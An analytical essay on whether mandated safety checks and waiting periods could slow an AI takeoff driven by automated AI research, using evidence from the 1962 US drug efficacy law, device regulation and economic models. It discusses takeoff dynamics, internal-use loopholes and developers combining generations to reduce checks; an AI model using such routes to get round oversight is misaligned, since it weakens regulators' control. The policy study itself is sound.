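# How Much Safety Requirements Could Slow an AI Takeoff: Evidence from Drugs, Medical Devices and Genetic Engineering

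## The question and the argument from regulated industries

An AI takeoff is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. Many of the people who build these systems want the option of slowing a takeoff, and the most familiar legal tool for doing so is a safety requirement, under which a developer has to show that a system is safe before going further with it. There is little direct evidence on how such a requirement would affect AI, but economists and historians have spent decades measuring the effects of similar requirements on medicines, medical devices and genetic engineering. How far safety requirements could slow an AI takeoff depends partly on how much of that experience carries over to AI.

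### How AI research can speed itself up

Building a leading AI model takes engineering and research. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes engineering as writing the code, setting up the computers and overseeing the training. It describes research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. In automated AI research, AI systems do both kinds of work themselves to produce better AI systems.

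Once AI systems do enough AI research, each better model does more and better research, so the next model comes sooner. *RSI Is the New AGI* credits the mathematician I. J. Good with the most famous early statement of this idea. He argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. The "RSI" in the title stands for recursive self-improvement, the extreme case in which an AI system designs and trains its successor with no human help.

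Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including AI research. A takeoff could begin without AGI, because a system that writes excellent code and runs experiments well can speed up AI research even if it is bad at many other jobs. But AGI would remove the last steps at which the research has to wait for a person.

The process may not keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. The extra labour could add little to total effort, because experiments also need computing power, and having more AI researchers doesn't increase the supply of chips.

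Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic assembled about 15,000 tasks from a month of internal work records, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated each one was. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work Anthropic measured, but no part of that work ran without people.

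The company was estimating its own progress and used its own model as the judge, so the exact percentage is somewhat suspect. The rise from under 1% in six months is harder to explain away. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and barely change the pace if the other three quarters determined how long the work took.

The unevenness shows up in Anthropic's tests. The company gives each new Claude the same exercise: take some code that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to get to fourfold. (The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so nobody should expect real training runs to speed up by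 that much.)

The results for judgment are different. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive path, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how things turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

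### How fast AI is improving now

The most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times paid professionals on a set of tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

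According to Anthropic's essay, time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in March 2025. By May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could then measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, while the older rate that Anthropic cites, a doubling every seven months, multiplied it by a little more than three.

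A 16-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended. METR's human testers are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. The trend also rests mostly on software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and models did much worse when METR tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

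The trend is therefore good evidence that AI is rapidly taking over the parts of AI research with a clear measure of success, and weaker evidence about the rest. It also doesn't show whether AI is causing its own progress to speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR studied this question inside Anthropic and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because of AI.

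When some steps of a process speed up, the slower steps limit how fast the whole process can go. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it because Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. A mandatory safety check would be a bottleneck that a government imposes on purpose. A one-month check adds little if a developer takes a year to build each model, but it doubles the time between models if automated research cuts that year to a month.

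### What a safety requirement could look like

An approval rule legally bars a product or activity until a regulator has seen the required tests and agreed to it. New medicines are the standard example. An alignment check is a test or review of whether an AI system reliably does what its developers intend. The system must pass before the developer may take a further step, such as releasing it or using it to build another model. Companies can impose alignment checks on themselves. A check becomes part of an approval rule when the law makes it compulsory and gives a regulator the final decision.

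A waiting period is a cruder requirement that sets a fixed minimum time between finishing a model and when the developer may use it for a stated purpose. Better testing tools could make an alignment check quicker, but they would not shorten a waiting period unless the law changed.

How much a safety rule could slow an AI takeoff depends heavily on which uses it covers. Automated AI research is a form of internal use, which means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. A company could use a model to develop the next one without ever putting it on the market, so rules about what companies may sell might not restrict this research.

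Proposals to slow AI, once fringe, now come from leaders of AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without stopping progress for good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he wants companies to take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided researchers used the time well.

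"Slowing a takeoff" can mean at least three things. Suppose that without any rule a takeoff would start in January 2029 and last twelve months. A rule could make it start later by holding up the first system capable of driving it, so that the same twelve months of progress begin in July. A rule could also make the takeoff last longer, perhaps twenty-four months instead of twelve, if it applied to every generation, meaning each model that developers then use to build the next. Or progress might end at a lower final level, because the regulator refuses to approve the most capable systems or because developers give up on designs that they don't expect to be approved.

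Slowing a takeoff and delaying its start are not equally useful. Amodei argued against the 2023 calls for a pause on the grounds that the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, whereas current ones offer plenty to study. By that reasoning, extra months would be more useful during a takeoff, when powerful systems are available to examine, than before it. A longer takeoff also gives institutions more time to react to each step, while a later start gives them more time to prepare but leaves the takeoff just as fast.

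### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting safety requirements to slow a takeoff, on the evidence of other industries, runs as follows.

1. Approval rules slowed innovation in the industries that had them. It would count against this if new products had kept arriving at the same rate, or if the decline had begun before the rules or had been just as steep where there were none.
2. The ways in which the rules slowed innovation would also act on AI. It would count against this if most of the slowing came from something AI lacks, such as the need to follow patients for years.
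3. The check sits inside the loop by which AI improves AI. It would count against this if developers could go on using unapproved models to build their successors.
4. The rule survives competition. It would count against this if governments have usually loosened such rules once foreign rivals pulled ahead, or if the work simply moved to places without them.

The conclusion is that mandatory alignment checks would substantially slow an AI takeoff.

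The argument needs all four premises, and it fails in a different way without each one. Suppose approval rules slow innovation for reasons that apply to AI, and hold up under competition, but cover only public release. Customers would then get new models later, while research inside the companies continued much as before. The takeoff might look slower to the public than it was. If instead the checks cover internal use but bind only some developers, those developers slow down and the others may catch up or take the lead. Anthropic makes this point about a pause by a single company, which it thinks would mostly change who is in front.

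The step from other industries to AI seems the easiest to challenge. Drug trials are slow partly because human bodies take time to respond. Anthropic's essay grants that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades. Software tests have no such minimum duration. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs behind one time-horizon measurement could in theory finish in about a day, although in practice the whole process takes at least one or two weeks. Those runs measure ability, and a convincing alignment check might well take longer, but it would not have to wait for a patient to get better or worse.

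This objection is weaker than it looks if approval rules also slow innovation by other routes. A company that has to pay for more tests, or can't predict what the regulator will accept, may start fewer projects, and that could happen in any industry. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on which route caused most of the slowdown.

All four premises can also be true to different degrees. A rule can slow innovation a little or a lot, cover some or most internal use, and last five years before a government weakens it. Showing that each premise is roughly true would establish that checks slow a takeoff by some amount. Showing that they slow it substantially requires numerical estimates of how long the checks last and how often they apply.

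### Why drugs, devices and genetic engineering

In each of these industries, a fast-moving technology had to pass a mandatory check before it could be used, and researchers could measure the effects. The United States tightened its drug requirements at a known date, so economists can compare the flow of new medicines before and after. The same medical device has often faced a stricter rule in one place than in another, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the rule from whatever else was happening in the industry at the time. Genetic engineering has had restrictions on both laboratory experiments and product sales. The difference between these is close to the difference between regulating a developer's internal use of a model and regulating its release.

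The choice of cases makes it more likely that the evidence overstates how much a typical check would slow AI. Economists tend to study approval rules that they suspect had large effects, so requirements that companies met easily attract fewer papers. All three industries also make things that act on living organisms, where testing is slow and mistakes can be irreversible. But the cases could also understate the slowdown, because none of these technologies improved itself. A late drug does not usually delay the invention of the next one, whereas a late AI model might if developers needed it to build its successor.

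## How an approval rule slows innovation, and when a delay becomes a lower rate

People who want approval rules for AI usually have in mind the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides which new medicines and high-risk medical devices companies may sell. In October, Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped create modern AI, wants a similar system for AI. An FDA-style rule affects innovation in several ways, one of which can speed it up.

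### What approval regulation is

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a combination of two powers. The regulator makes a firm test its product before taking some further step, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. A government can have either power without the other. A 2023 US executive order, for example, made developers of certain AI models report test results but gave nobody a veto. Many licences give the regulator a veto but require the applicant only to pay a fee or fill in a form, not to run an experiment. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that even the FDA mostly inspects food rather than approving it.

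A regulator's veto can apply before a product is ready for sale. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to study a new drug in people and again to market it. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether an AI rule should likewise cover steps before release, such as a large training run or the operation of a big data centre. One reason to cover them is that someone could steal an AI model that its developer never released, whereas a failed drug does little harm if it stays off the market.

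They doubt that the conditions for an effective approval rule exist in AI yet. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can use large trials to estimate how often it happens. Nobody has equally well-established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. Without such indicators, a developer may not know which tests will satisfy the regulator, and so can't predict how long approval will take.

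### Four effects on innovation

The most obvious effect of an approval rule is that a product goes on sale later, after the tests and the regulator's decision.

Producing the evidence also costs money. Carpenter and Ezell say the main cost of approval regulation is the experiments that come before the decision, so faster decisions would leave most of that cost in place. Regulators usually require stronger evidence than firms would, which leads firms to test more than they otherwise would. Only this extra testing is an effect of the rule. AI companies already run safety tests on their models, so a law requiring the same tests would add little beyond the time the regulator takes to decide.

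Some projects never start because the delay before revenue arrives can be enough to deter a company. At an interest rate of 7%, a dollar that arrives ten years late is worth about 51 cents, so a ten-year test roughly halves the value of a project even if the test is free and the product always passes. A three-month test reduces the value by less than 2%, although the loss would be larger for an AI model that rivals overtook during those months.

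Abandoned projects are hard to count because they leave little trace. One way to look for them is to check whether patenting changes when an industry's legal risks change. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. Liability means paying for harm afterwards, so this is only indirect evidence about approval rules, but it suggests that companies respond to legal risk by trying fewer things.

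The remaining effect, buyers' confidence, works in the opposite direction. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the FDA turned a trade full of snake oil salesmen into a market for drugs that people trust. On this view, companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until they needed evidence to sell them.

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) turns this argument into a mathematical model. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows a product's true quality, but both can learn from trials that succeed or fail. Suppose the firm's knowledge amounts to four successes in ten trials, an estimated quality of 0.40, and the regulator requires 0.41. Without a regulator, the firm in this model would sell the product at once, because further trials cost money and any product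 it sells earns something. With the regulator, it has to run another trial. A success raises its estimate to 5/11, or about 0.45, which is above the requirement, and a failure lowers it to 4/11, or about 0.36. Either result provides more information about the product than there would have been without the regulator.

In Carpenter and colleagues' model, buyers with this kind of information use more of the product and switch more readily to better versions, even if approval barely improves average quality. The model leaves out many of the costs of approval, so it shows that the confidence effect can exist but not that it is large. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) provides some evidence that the effect matters in practice. It studies stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, and finds that under the stricter US rules products arrive later, cost more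 to bring to market, and sometimes never enter. But it also estimates that the European market would shrink significantly without any testing.

I would expect confidence to matter less in a takeoff than in medicine. 

A developer that uses its own model for research doesn't need to persuade customers. But approval could still bring more revenue and investment, which would pay for more chips and research. A count of new products before and after a rule therefore measures the net result of all four effects.

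### When a delay lowers the rate of progress

A delay is how much later one product arrives, and the rate of progress is how much improvement arrives per year. A rule can cause a long delay without lowering the rate.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop each product and a new rule adds a 6-month check. If the products are independent, the company can start the second while the regulator is still checking the first. If the company needs each product to build the next, it has to wait for approval before continuing.

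| Product | Month of arrival, no rule | With the check, independent products | With the check, dependent products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| 3 | 36 | 42 | 54 |
| 4 | 48 | 54 | 72 |
| 5 | 60 | 66 | 90 |

The independent products are all six months late, but one still arrives every 12 months. The dependent products arrive every 18 months, and the fifth is two and a half years late. Even if the check took ten years, the independent products would still arrive once a year, each ten years late.

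That result depends on the company being able to afford many tests at once. With a ten-year test and one new product a year, ten products are in testing at any time. A company that could pay for only five would have to halve its output. Counting products in the first years of a rule can also be misleading. If every new product suddenly needed a ten-year test, none would arrive for a decade, even if the long-run rate was going to recover completely.

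Economists call innovation sequential when each invention builds on the one before. Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, give the example of spreadsheets, where Lotus 1-2-3 built on VisiCalc and Excel built on Lotus. They find that patents can encourage one-off inventions yet hold back a sequence, because blocking one step also blocks later steps. A safety check is a different kind of barrier, but it can also delay later steps by holding up the one they build on.

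Most real industries are somewhere in between. What researchers learn from one drug often helps them design another, though they can usually start on the second before the first is approved. AI developers can also reuse some ideas and code without using the latest model. The more of the research AI does, the closer AI development comes to the dependent case.

### What a wait costs at every generation

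For a sequence of *n* dependent generations, the total time is the sum of the development times and the waits:

T = (d₁ + w₁) + (d₂ + w₂) + … + (dₙ + wₙ)

Here *d* is the time to develop a generation and *w* is the wait before the developer may use it to build the next. If *d* and *w* are the same for every generation, *n* generations take *n* × (*d* + *w*), which is 1 + *w*/*d* times as long as they would take without the rule.

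A fixed wait takes up a larger share of the total time as development gets faster. A three-month wait is 20% of the total when development takes a year, 50% when it takes three months and 75% when it takes one month. However fast the research becomes, the developer can't complete more than four generations a year.

Whether *w* is above zero depends on the rule. A check that applies only to public release leaves *w* at zero. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes a proposal that would raise it by requiring companies to evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors. Lorica finds this more practical than a ban on self-improvement but asks who would set the criteria.

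Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar speed limit using a model of continuous progress. In the model, R measures how much an improvement in AI boosts further research relative to how quickly that research gets harder. Small gains compound if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. There is a delay, τ, between an improvement and its effect on later research. As research becomes very fast, the growth rate of a small gain approaches ln(R)/τ. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the gain can double no faster than every six months. Adding a three-month wait to the delay raises the minimum doubling time to nine months.

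The delay doesn't affect whether R is above 1, so in this model waiting can slow a takeoff but can't prevent one. Refusing approval can prevent one because it lowers R, which Burtsev calculates by multiplying the potential boost to research by the fraction that survives evaluation and reaches the next system. If R were 1.5 and refusals halved that fraction, R would drop to 0.75 and gains would stop compounding. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured R directly.

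Developers already face something like a wait at each generation, because they have to train new models. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that retraining would make progress take only about 20% longer to accelerate. That estimate assumes developers use some of their efficiency gains to gradually shorten training runs. In a separate calculation that starts with a 100-day training run just as AI takes over the research, retraining makes the takeoff last about three times as long.

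The small estimate is a poor guide to how much a fixed waiting period would slow a takeoff, but it may be a better guide to the effect of an alignment check, provided the check gets faster along with everything else.

The formula can also overstate how much waiting slows progress. A developer can keep working on the next model while a regulator examines the current one. If it can work at half speed using an older, approved model, a three-month wait sets it back only a month and a half.

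Developers could also take fewer, larger steps. Suppose eight generations take one month each to develop, with a three-month wait after each, for a total of 32 months. Combining them into four generations of two months each cuts the total to 20 months. Developers would lose some of the benefit of using each improved model along the way, and the regulator would have to assess bigger jumps in capability. Regulators might try to prevent this by requiring a check after smaller changes, but they would then have to define what counts as a new model. Carpenter and Ezell note that this is hard because further training, or new software around a model, can change what it does.

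### Why faster progress might justify slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how much slowing would be desirable, which is a separate question from how much a rule slows progress. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

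Society learns how dangerous the technology is by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster seem less likely, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least harm. Private firms adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that when a technology's potential damages are large, faster improvement eventually justifies slower adoption, for two reasons. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse. It also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay now gives up relatively little.

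In their example, people discount the future at 4% a year, the old technology improves at 2% a year, and the chance that a disaster will ever happen is initially 20%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves at 3.8%. But when damages are small enough that the new technology is still worth using after a disaster, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

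The result depends heavily on how people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the speed of learning doesn't depend on how widely the technology is used. Gans shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if regulators learn mainly from real-world use, faster adoption generally looks better because it reveals harms sooner.

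The 40 and 60 years are recommendations for how quickly an economy should take up a technology, not predictions of how long a takeoff would last under regulation. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the technology's rate of improvement as fixed, so it improves just as fast even if nobody uses it. But restricting the use of AI in AI research could lower that rate.

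## Drugs: what proof of efficacy did to the flow of new medicines

In October 1962 the US Congress passed a law requiring drug companies to prove that a new medicine works before they sell it. Over the rest of the decade, companies introduced fewer than half as many new medicines a year in the United States as before. Economists have argued ever since about how much of that fall the law caused, and whether drugs came later or companies developed fewer.

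### The approval path before and after 1962

From 1938, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Sales could begin if the agency didn't object within a fixed period, 180 days at most. According to *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, a review of the economic research by Danzon and Keuffel (2014), the 1962 amendments also required companies to prove efficacy. They usually did this through trials that randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo, with neither patients nor doctors knowing which. The amendments also removed the FDA's deadline and gave it control over testing, so a company had to submit animal results and a plan before it could give a drug to anyone.

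Congress acted because of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had already kept it off the US market under the old rules. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, a critical 1975 history of the law, Wardell and Lasagna argue that the new requirements would not have prevented a similar disaster.

Today a drug goes through laboratory and animal tests, then small trials in people to check safety and find a dose, then larger trials to look for a benefit, and finally trials big enough to prove one. Danzon and Keuffel estimate that getting from discovery to approval takes about twelve years on average, and trials in people commonly take six or seven of those. Under a system that dates from the 1990s, the FDA aims to review the results within ten months, or six for drugs that meet an unmet need. Even if the FDA decided instantly, it would therefore save less than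 a tenth of the total time.

Testing and review both took longer after 1962. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, a 1978 comparison of the United States and Britain by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, uses estimates that the FDA's review lengthened from seven months before the 1962 law to 27 months by 1967. Around 1980, Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* that review took an average of 20 months, of which the FDA was responsible for 17 and the companies for three.

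The time from first spending on a drug to its sale rose from two and a half years in the mid-1950s to eight years by 1970, though Grabowski and colleagues admit that these figures are rough. The longer review accounts for about 20 months of that five-and-a-half-year increase, and longer development, including the extra testing, accounts for the rest.

### The fall in new drugs

The usual starting point is *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), in which the economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

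A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the law, so Peltzman built a model to predict it. He assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, and that this number depends on how many prescriptions people fill and how much they spend on doctors. Each year, companies close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they already have:

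new drugs this year = *a* + *b* × prescriptions + *c* × spending on doctors − *k* × drugs already introduced

The equation uses the logarithms of prescriptions and spending from about two years earlier, because developing a drug took about that long at the time. Peltzman estimated the constants from data for 1948 to 1962. He estimated *k* at 0.67, meaning that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. He then put in the actual prescriptions and spending for the years after 1962, and the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall, about 25 drugs a year, to the law.

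The biggest problem for this conclusion is that the number of new drugs began falling before the law passed. Companies introduced 63 new drugs in 1959 and only 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman argues that his equation accounts for nearly all of that slump. The industry had been through an earlier boom and slump since the war, and his figures implied that a partial recovery was due.

That conclusion depends heavily on just fifteen data points. The equation also doesn't account for changes in science, so if good ideas for drugs were running out in the 1960s, Peltzman's method would attribute the resulting drop in new drugs to the law.

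Grabowski and colleagues make this objection and list several other changes from about the same time. Companies had already found many of the easier drugs. Safety testing had become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies might have adopted the new tests voluntarily to protect their reputations. Thalidomide had also made doctors and companies more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", this caution would have cut the number of adventurous new drugs.

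### Britain as a comparison

These other changes should have affected Britain too. It had a strong drug industry and had suffered directly from thalidomide, and its scientists read the same journals. But Britain introduced only a safety review in 1963 and didn't require proof of efficacy until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced for every million inflation-adjusted dollars it spent on research.

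| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, output per research dollar fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and a third in Britain. If the causes of the British fall also cut American output per dollar to a third, something else must have halved it again. Grabowski and colleagues made the same comparison more carefully, using regressions, and estimated that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3.

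Britain provided a second test when its own efficacy law took effect in 1971. From 1966–70 to 1970–74, British output per research dollar fell by 58%, compared with 26% in the United States.

The comparison probably understates the law's effect in some respects. British companies wanted to sell in America, so the American law raised their costs too, but Grabowski and colleagues attribute none of the British decline before 1971 to regulation. They also bias the comparison in the other direction by treating all of 1962 as coming after the law, although the slump to 27 drugs came before it.

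Almost all of the extra American decline happened at the start. Between 1962–66 and 1966–70, American output per dollar fell by 28%, less than the 38% fall in Britain. The law seems to have lowered American output per dollar once and kept it down, with no sign that the gap with Britain continued to widen.

Wiggins (1979), in *Product quality regulation and innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, analyzed the slump of the early 1960s by drug class instead of using national totals, and found strong support for the view that something other than regulation had started it. However, Danzon and Keuffel report that his 1981 study found a large increase in the research cost of each approved drug, which varied a good deal between classes. The two findings are compatible if the industry was already in a slump and the law then stopped it from recovering.

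### Drugs that reached Britain first

Wardell and Lasagna compared the drugs available to patients in Britain and the United States. Of the drugs available in only one of the two countries at the end of 1971, Britain had nearly four times as many as the United States. They also added up each country's lead, in years, on the drugs that both had, and Britain's total was double that of the United States.

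Some of these delays lasted years. Cromolyn sodium, which helps prevent asthma attacks, reached American patients five and a half years after British ones, and the United States was the 56th country to get it. The antipsychotic haloperidol took six years to reach the American market.

The differences were clearest for drugs that treat the heart, the lungs and the digestive system. For cancer drugs, each country had about the same number that the other lacked. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that one reason for such variation is that it is presumably much easier to prove that an antibiotic works than that a heart drug does. An infection usually clears up within days or weeks, while a blood-pressure drug may prevent a stroke that would have happened ten years later.

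The time needed to prove efficacy can't be the whole explanation, though. Wardell (1979), in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, reports that the FDA approved no new blood-pressure drugs between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. Approvals then resumed, partly because new managers took over the FDA division responsible. The efficacy requirement was the same before and after, so some of the delay must have come from how particular officials applied it.

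Most of this is evidence of delay. A drug that Americans got six years late still existed, and researchers everywhere could learn from it. Comparing the drugs available in the two countries can't show how many drugs were never developed.

### Whether the missing drugs worked

The law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market, so some of the fall was intended. If most of the missing drugs didn't work, the law did little harm to real progress.

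Peltzman looked for signs of this in several places, including hospital purchases. Hospital committees should be better than ordinary doctors at spotting useless drugs, and at first they bought far fewer of the new drugs introduced just before the law. In their first year, these drugs made up about 6% of hospital sales in the relevant categories, against 14% elsewhere. But the committees were mostly slower to adopt the drugs rather than unwilling to. After four years, the drugs' share of hospital sales had doubled to 12%, close to their share elsewhere.

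He also went through the American Medical Association's published drug evaluations and counted the new drugs that the association suggested might be ineffective, or no better than something cheaper. He found 16 among 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62, and nine among 94 introduced in 1964–70. The share of doubtful drugs fell from 20% to about 10%. Without them, the number of new drugs fell from roughly 33 a year before the law to 15 after it, a drop of 56%, compared with 61% when all new drugs are counted.

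Sales figures also suggest that the law removed more than minor products. Grabowski and colleagues found that new drugs' share of total drug sales fell from 20% in 1957–61 to 5.5% in 1967–71. If the law had removed only minor products, sales should have held up better than the number of drugs.

None of this evidence is as good as a trial. Patients often get better on their own, so doctors can prescribe a useless drug for years, which is the reason for requiring randomised trials. Peltzman's count also leaves out products that combined existing drugs, and the medical association criticised those products heavily. Still, the missing drugs could have been mostly worthless only if hospitals, doctors and the association's reviewers had all made the same mistake.

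### How much of the fall survives

Lengthening development times also temporarily reduced the number of new drugs arriving in the 1960s. By Grabowski and colleagues' estimates of development times, the drugs that arrived in the eight years from 1963 to 1970 came from only about five and a third years of project starts. That alone would cut the count by a third, or about 14 drugs a year, which could account for more than half of the shortfall that Peltzman attributed to the law.

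A substantial fall in output per research dollar remains after correcting for the growing delay between research spending and the drugs it produces. If the delay were the full explanation, the 1962 law would have postponed new drugs without causing a lasting fall in their rate. But when Grabowski and colleagues allowed for the delay in their regression, their two estimates of how much the law multiplied the cost of a drug barely changed, going from 2.36 to 2.16 and from 1.86 to 1.83.

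Peltzman also made a rough comparison with Britain, using Wardell's counts. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. The main estimates look like this:

| How the fall is measured | Fall in new drugs |
|---|---|
| Peltzman's averages before and after the law | 61% |
| The same averages without the doubtful drugs | 56% |
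| American introductions relative to British ones | 54% |
| Grabowski and colleagues, per research dollar, allowing for longer development | 45–54% |
| Fall from the 1962 low of 27, without the doubtful drugs | 33% |

The 33% estimate is deliberately low because it assumes that the 1962 slump was normal for the industry and that no recovery was coming. The 61% estimate is high because it attributes the entire change to the law. A fall of between a third and 60% remains defensible despite the objections, and about half is the best single estimate.

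### How long trials change what companies work on

A company choosing which drug to develop has to consider how long the trial will take. Budish, Roin and Williams study the effect of this on cancer research in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research* (2015). A cancer trial usually has to show that patients live longer, which can be fairly quick when they are very ill but takes much more time when most of them will survive for years. Trials are therefore shorter for late-stage cancer than for early-stage cancer or prevention. Budish and colleagues find that companies do less research on patient groups whose treatments take longer to reach the market.

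They offer two explanations. Companies may simply care too much about quick returns. The other possibility is that patents last for a fixed time, and much of it passes during the trial. Suppose a company takes out a 20-year patent just before testing begins. A five-year trial leaves it 15 years of protected sales, and a 15-year trial leaves it five. (Since 1984, US law has given companies up to five of the lost years back.)

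This is evidence about the direction of research more than the amount. A company that avoids early-stage cancer might spend the same money on late-stage cancer, and total spending would not change. The loss falls on patients whose treatments take longest to test.

Longer FDA reviews may also reduce the number of drugs that companies develop. Chorniy and Bailey studied drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and found that where the FDA took three months longer on average to review a type of drug, companies had one fewer drug of that type in development. Some of this link may not be causal, because the FDA could well take longer to review drugs for poorly understood diseases, and companies have other reasons to avoid those.

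Regulators can shorten a trial by accepting an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of longer survival. Budish and colleagues consider this as a possible remedy. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* gives two reasons to doubt that it saves much time. Researchers first need many trials to establish that the early sign predicts survival. Companies may also use the quicker measure to test drugs on patients who are less ill, which gives them a larger market but makes the trial longer again.

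AI developers don't depend on 20-year patents, but a rival can make a model obsolete within months. If some kinds of AI system took much longer to check than others, developers would have a similar reason to work on the ones that are quicker to check. That might slow particular lines of research a great deal but AI as a whole much less.

### Why the cost of each drug kept rising

The research cost of a new drug kept rising long after the 1960s. Danzon and Keuffel cite estimates of $138 million per approved drug in the 1970s, $318 million in the 1980s, $802 million in the 1990s and $1.2–1.3 billion in the 2000s. These figures include the cost of failed drugs, and roughly half of each is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Between 1980 and 2011 the industry's research spending rose steadily, but the number of new drugs stayed fairly flat.

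Regulation doesn't easily explain this ninefold increase, because the formal requirements barely changed. Constant requirements can make every drug expensive, but they can't explain why drugs became more expensive each decade.

One common explanation is that companies treated the easier diseases first and then had to move on to harder ones. Trials also enrolled more patients and put each one through more procedures, while medical care itself became more expensive. In the 1990s, the cost of clinical trials rose by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.3% for preclinical work. New laboratory technology had just transformed the search for promising compounds, but it did not lead to a large increase in new medicines, partly because every candidate still had to go through trials in people.

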